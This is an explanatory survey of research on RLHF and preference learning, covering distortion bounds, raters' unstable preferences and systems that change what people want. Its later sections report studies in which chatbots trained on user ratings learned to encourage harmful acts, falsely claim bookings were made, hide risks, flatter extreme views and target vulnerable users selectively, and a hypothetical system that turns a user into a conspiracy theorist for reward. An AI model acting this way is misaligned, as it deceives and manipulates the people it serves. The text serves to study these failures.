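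Dong and colleagues also cite a result by Xiao and colleagues (2025) that RLHF does follow majority preferences if each comparison has a single rater. However, the "majority" on each pair is then just that rater's choice. If a different random rater judges each pair in the 60–40 example, the three votes form a cycle 24% of the time, even though the population has a clear majority favourite.

The choice of method matters even when majority preferences contain no cycles. One response then beats every other by majority vote, and Nash learning without a KL penalty would return it, but a Bradley–Terry fit can still rank another response first.

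### How much average utility can a method lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares methods by the average utility they give people. It assumes that each person assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and votes according to a Bradley–Terry model based on their own utilities, with the same $\kappa$ for everyone. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the method's policy, given unlimited comparisons. If the distortion is 2, the policy might achieve only half the average utility that was possible.

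They proved that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

For large $\kappa$ this is about $\kappa/2$. To see where the loss comes from, take $\kappa = 5$ and suppose that about 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority's votes are more lopsided, but the logistic curve flattens at large gaps, so their votes understate how much more they care. Every pair splits 50–50, so nothing in the votes identifies the special response. Yet its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others.

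Nash learning achieves this limit exactly. The proof uses the fact that its policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility. Let $U(\pi)$ be a policy's average utility and $\pi^\circ$ the best policy. By bounding the logistic curve with straight lines, Gölz and colleagues show that

$$0 \;\le\; \mathcal{P}(\pi_{\mathrm{Nash}} \succ \pi^\circ) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \kappa\left[\tfrac14\,U(\pi_{\mathrm{Nash}}) - \frac{\sigma(\kappa)-\frac12}{\kappa}\,U(\pi^\circ)\right]$$

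and rearranging gives the bound. RLHF and DPO have a weaker guarantee, the square of the same expression, and it holds only when no KL limit restricts the policy. The table shows the share of the best average utility that each method is certain to achieve.

| κ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | RLHF or DPO, no KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 92% | 85% |
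| 5 | 99.3% | 39% | 16% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 20% | 4% |

More reliable raters make the guarantee worse because their votes show which option they prefer but little about how strongly they prefer it. RLHF's true worst case may be better than the table suggests, though for large $\kappa$ its distortion is at least about twice that of Nash learning.

Nash learning keeps its guarantee under a KL limit, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\kappa$. For example, suppose $\kappa = 10$ and nearly everyone values response L at 1, J at 0.1 and K at 0, but one person in 5,000 values K at 1 and both J and L at 0. J and K both lose almost every comparison with L, but K loses slightly less often because those few people almost always choose it. If L appears in the data tens of thousands of times as often as J or K, comparisons with L dominate the fit and K gets a higher reward than J. If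 the reference policy also almost never returns L, and the KL limit keeps the trained policy from returning it much more often, RLHF favours K over J, even though K's average utility is about 500 times lower.

This example works only if the compared responses look very different from the reference policy's. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from the reference policy, which is closer to ordinary practice. Their bounds also assume the logistic curve and a shared $\kappa$. The guarantees fail if raters' error rates don't reflect how much they care.

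All these methods give every user the same policy. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) instead lets the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to, which a chatbot might infer from account settings. Its algorithm achieves the Nash learning bound for every group at once, even when groups overlap, and still needs only one comparison per person. The number of comparisons needed grows slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

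They tested it by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. When nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite, the group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership is unrelated to what people like, the original limit still applies.

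## What if preferences change, or the system changes them?

RLHF normally assumes that each rater has a fixed reward, even if raters disagree with one another. Let $r_t$ be the reward behind a person's choices at time $t$. Under this stability assumption, $r_t$ is the same function $r$ during labelling, training and deployment, and nothing the policy does can change $r$.

Developers fit the reward model by maximising a log-likelihood that assumes fixed preferences, since it uses the same $r$ for every vote, even if the votes are months apart. Suppose a rater's reward gap between two responses is 1 during the first half of the labelling and −1 during the second. The rater chooses the first response 73% of the time early on and 27% of the time later, so the pooled votes split evenly. The fitted gap is therefore 0, which is wrong for both halves.

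The training objective then averages $r(x,y)$ over the policy's responses, as if $r$ did not depend on the policy. If the policy can change people's preferences, the reward does depend on it, and the relevant average is $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r_\pi(x,y)]$. A policy can raise this average by producing better responses or by changing what people count as better.

Suppose a rater prefers a short answer to a long one on Monday but chooses the long one on Friday. The change could have any of four explanations, and the two votes would look the same under each. It might be chance, in which case more votes would average it out. Friday's instructions might have asked for the more thorough answer and so helped create the preference. The rater might have discovered during the week that short answers left out things they needed, which would be a good reason to trust the later vote. Or a week with a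 long-winded chatbot might have changed the rater's taste, and then it isn't clear which vote the developer should follow.

### Do raters give the same answer twice?

Most preference datasets don't include repeated answers to the same question from the same person, so there is little direct evidence of whether preferences change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use stored information about people, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of responses to their own queries after three days. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. This rose to 74% where they had first called one response "much better" and fell to 59% where they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons that difference could easily be due to chance.

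If a rater picks their usual favourite with probability $p$ each time, two of their ratings of the same pair agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Agreement of 68% corresponds to $p = 0.8$, or a reward gap of about 1.4. This calculation treats every disagreement as a reversal, although some raters may have switched to "about the same".

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study, of moral choices rather than chatbot responses. In three to five sessions over up to two weeks, 404 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six questions came up repeatedly. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question, and more often when it involved more trade-offs. A 20% departure rate means a $p$ of 0.8, so the least stable of these questions were about as unstable as the chatbot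 comparisons.

The Boltzmann model predicts more reversals on close questions, so chance could explain that part of the result. But Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate decision rule to each person's answers in each session, and the rules agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew. Many people relied on fewer of the patients' features in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired, and we can't tell which from their choices alone. Giving recent votes more weight makes sense if people are working out their views but would be a mistake if they are getting tired.

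People whose answers and decision rules both shifted were also harder to predict. When the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for people who were steady in both.

### Preferences that the question helps to create

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people may choose option A over option B but give B a higher numerical value. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind. If people judge chatbot responses this way, a reward model fitted to comparisons and one fitted to ratings could rank the same two responses differently, no matter how much data each had.

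*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* looks for such effects in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The researchers found three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent in meaning. In 17% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in more technical language. Some of this may be ordinary noise, which the researchers couldn't measure because the dataset contains no identical prompts.

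Averaging over more people may not remove the problem. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, and leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings could be an artefact, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary.

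A different kind of experiment tests whether raters know what they chose. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare chatbot responses and then explain their choices. On four trials per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had selected. People failed to report the switch in 91% of the 200 trials, and some praised the rejected response in detail. Because the switch came after they had chosen, the result shows how little people retain about a choice between two unfamiliar texts, but it doesn't show that they would choose differently next time.

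AI judges can be swayed too. When Wu put explicit social pressure on 13 of them, the median judge abandoned its original choice 91% of the time. A developer might not notice unstable labels, because randomly reversing 10% of the training labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

One reasonable defence of training on constructed preferences is that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, we can call that a weak preference for A and fit it as usual. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* accepts this when the contexts bring out different legitimate considerations. It objects when choices vary with features a policy shouldn't learn from, such as wording or option order, or when the person had no preference at all. One rater in the PRISM dataset scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

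### Learning from someone who is still learning

Sometimes a person's choices change because they are finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models this by keeping the true reward fixed while the person's knowledge of it improves. The person repeatedly chooses an action and experiences its reward. An observer sees the actions but not the rewards, and tries to infer the reward function.

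What the observer can infer depends on how the learner behaves. One assumption is that the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning its average shortfall compared with always taking the best action shrinks to zero. The observer can then find the best action by assuming that the learner's most recent action is best. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall exceeds the learner's by at most 1.

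In general, though, the observer can't infer anything more. A viewer who always watches genre C has no regret if genres A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, or if all three have a reward of 2. The viewer's choices are the same in both cases, so no method can use them to tell the cases apart.

A learner who makes Boltzmann errors reveals more, as error-prone raters do. Suppose the learner is Boltzmann-rational about an estimate of the reward that converges to the true reward. The observer can then estimate the reward gap between two actions much as with votes, by dividing the log of the ratio of their choice counts by $\kappa$. If the learner's total estimation error over $T$ choices grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, the observer's average error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt T$. The observer has to know $\kappa$, and the bound becomes loose if the learner rarely takes some action. Abdel Sadek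 and colleagues conjecture bounds without that weakness but have not proved them.

The early choices cause a bias that fades slowly. Suppose the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, $\kappa = 1$, and the viewer begins by choosing genres at random. If half the data come from that period and half from after the viewer has learned the rewards, this calculation estimates the gaps between successive rewards as 0.31 and 0.55, when both are actually 1. If only a tenth of the data come from the random period, the estimates are 0.80 and 0.91. The calculation ranks the genres correctly in both cases, but KL-penalised training also depends on the sizes of the gaps.

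This model suits someone who watches films and notices which ones they enjoy. It suits a paid rater less well, because raters seldom find out how the response they chose would have worked out for the person who asked. The model also assumes that there is a fixed reward to discover.

### When the policy changes the person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the fixed reward. They extend the Markov decision process with a variable for the person's state of mind, $m$, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. Each state of mind has its own reward function $R_m(s,a,s')$, and the system's actions can change it:

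$$P(s_{t+1},\, m_{t+1} \mid s_t,\, m_t,\, a_t)$$

In an ordinary decision process, the best policy is the one with the highest total reward. When preferences can change, the same step can have a different reward for each state of mind, so someone has to decide which of those rewards to use to compare policies.

Their main example is a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first Bob dislikes this and values it at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further exposure at 100. Let doing nothing be worth 0. If Bob's current state of mind judges each step, showing him conspiracy theories for $H$ steps is worth

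$$-100 + 100(H-1)$$

which is positive whenever $H$ is above 2. Over ten steps the system gains 800 by changing Bob, although Bob as he was at the start would value the same ten steps at −1,000.

Carroll and colleagues proved a general version for a person with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If the long-run average reward after the change can be higher than any available without it, a system that maximises current satisfaction over a long enough period will bring the change about, because a gain at every step eventually outweighs any one-off loss of reward.

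They compare eight objectives. The table applies each to Bob over ten steps.

| Whose judgement counts | Does the system influence Bob? | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Yes, for a gain of 800 | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Yes, for a gain of 1,000 | Permits any influence the person ends up approving of |
| The person at the start | No | Locks in early preferences, and can leave the person unhappy later |
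| The person as they would have become without the system | No | Gives up on helping people to improve their preferences |
| The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | No | Often permits little beyond doing nothing |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | No | Weakens the system, and still permits influence that pays at once |
| One state of mind chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to justify the choice |
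| Every possible state of mind, each of which must be at least as satisfied as if the system did nothing | No | Often permits only doing nothing |

Judging a system by people's initial preferences protects Bob from manipulation if he starts out sceptical, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it rewards the system for keeping him one, even if he later has doubts. It can also lead the system to change people in ways they come to hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would be miserable as one. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

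Looking only one step ahead doesn't reliably help either. Clickbait gets a click now but loses trust later, so a far-sighted system avoids it but a short-sighted one doesn't. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist brings the loss first and the gain later, so a far-sighted system is the one more likely to do it.

The numbers don't show that Bob's change is bad. They could be the same if a good teacher gave him a piano lesson that he dreaded at first and then enjoyed. Adding −100 from one state of mind to 100 from another also assumes that both use the same scale, but pairwise votes don't determine the scale of a reward. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would, because they are tiny and the authors specify exactly how people change.

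RLHF corresponds to different rows of the table depending on the period we consider. Within one response, the rater judges after reading the whole text, so a response that persuades or flatters can win by changing the rater's preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare standard RLHF for language models to the objective that uses final preferences. Across a conversation, RLHF usually optimises only the next reply. Over months of use, a frozen reward model acts like the objective that uses initial preferences. Collecting new labels keeps the reward model up to date, but if the policy has changed the raters' preferences, the raters will approve of the change when they label.

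### Training on users' feedback

Paid raters usually judge a response and move on, and the policy has no information about who they are, whereas users stay longer and reveal more about themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

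They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round the chatbot talked to these users, collected their ratings and trained on them with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single ratings instead of pairs. The conversations covered four situations:

- Users tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft, gave good ratings for encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
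- Users wanted a ticket, but the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
- Users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, and gave better ratings later in the conversation if they did it. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their own views. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme those views were.

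Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and the researchers found the same pattern in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. In the third situation, as in Bob's case, the chatbot gained by changing what the user did and felt afterwards. In the others, it exploited weaknesses that were already in the ratings.

In the experiment with the most worrying result, only 2% of the users in the first situation rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

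The formula for the optimal policy helps explain why being rare doesn't protect these users. It sets the probabilities for each prompt separately, so the best-rated reply to a vulnerable user doesn't depend on how many such users there are. KTO has a different loss, but similar reasoning applies to any policy flexible enough to tell the users apart.

It also suggests why adding safety data did little good, since examples about other prompts need not change the best-rated reply to this one. Harmful behaviour remained even when safety data made up to 75% of the training examples. Having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and more often talked users out of making them, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training, and showed none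 when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

Because the users were simulated, the study can't be used to estimate how many real people would reward harmful advice. Williams and colleagues cite a study with real people by Wen and colleagues, published at about the same time, which found that RLHF can make language models better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers are right. This finding supports the general mechanism, though the stakes were lower and the evaluators had no history with the model.

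### Are preferences the right target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that these problems come from choosing the wrong target. In their view, people form preferences from their values and from reasons, so a preference is evidence about what matters to someone and can't be the final standard.

A natural way to handle changing preferences is to serve the ones a person would have if they knew more and had thought harder. This works for a rater who learns that short answers leave things out. It doesn't work when someone's values change without their becoming better informed, for example because they take up a new way of life or adapt to oppressive conditions. The old and new preferences then conflict, and a further preference can't settle which should count. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that satisfying people's preferences doesn't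 show whether a system respects their agency or has shaped what they want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with standards for its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant would be expected to act as a good assistant does, for example by admitting uncertainty about what people want and letting their values develop without manipulation. They argue that RLHF already works partly this way, because raters usually judge whether a response is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

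The critics largely accept the reply that a fixed reward is a workable approximation for many tasks. They consider a single reward reasonable for buying groceries, planning travel or solving maths homework, where people generally know how to weigh cost against quality. They also consider it reasonable to treat preferences as static when a system interacts with people only briefly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* likewise accepts that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response reflect stable preferences.

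The disagreement is therefore mainly about assistants that people use for many purposes over months or years. The case against fixed preferences is strong there, but standards have some of the same problems. They depend on asking people what a good assistant would do, and the answers can also vary with the wording, change over time and reflect the influence of the assistants people already use. One advantage of standards is that people can debate them openly before training begins. A rule against encouraging someone's addiction would also apply to the vulnerable 2% of users, whatever rating they gave.
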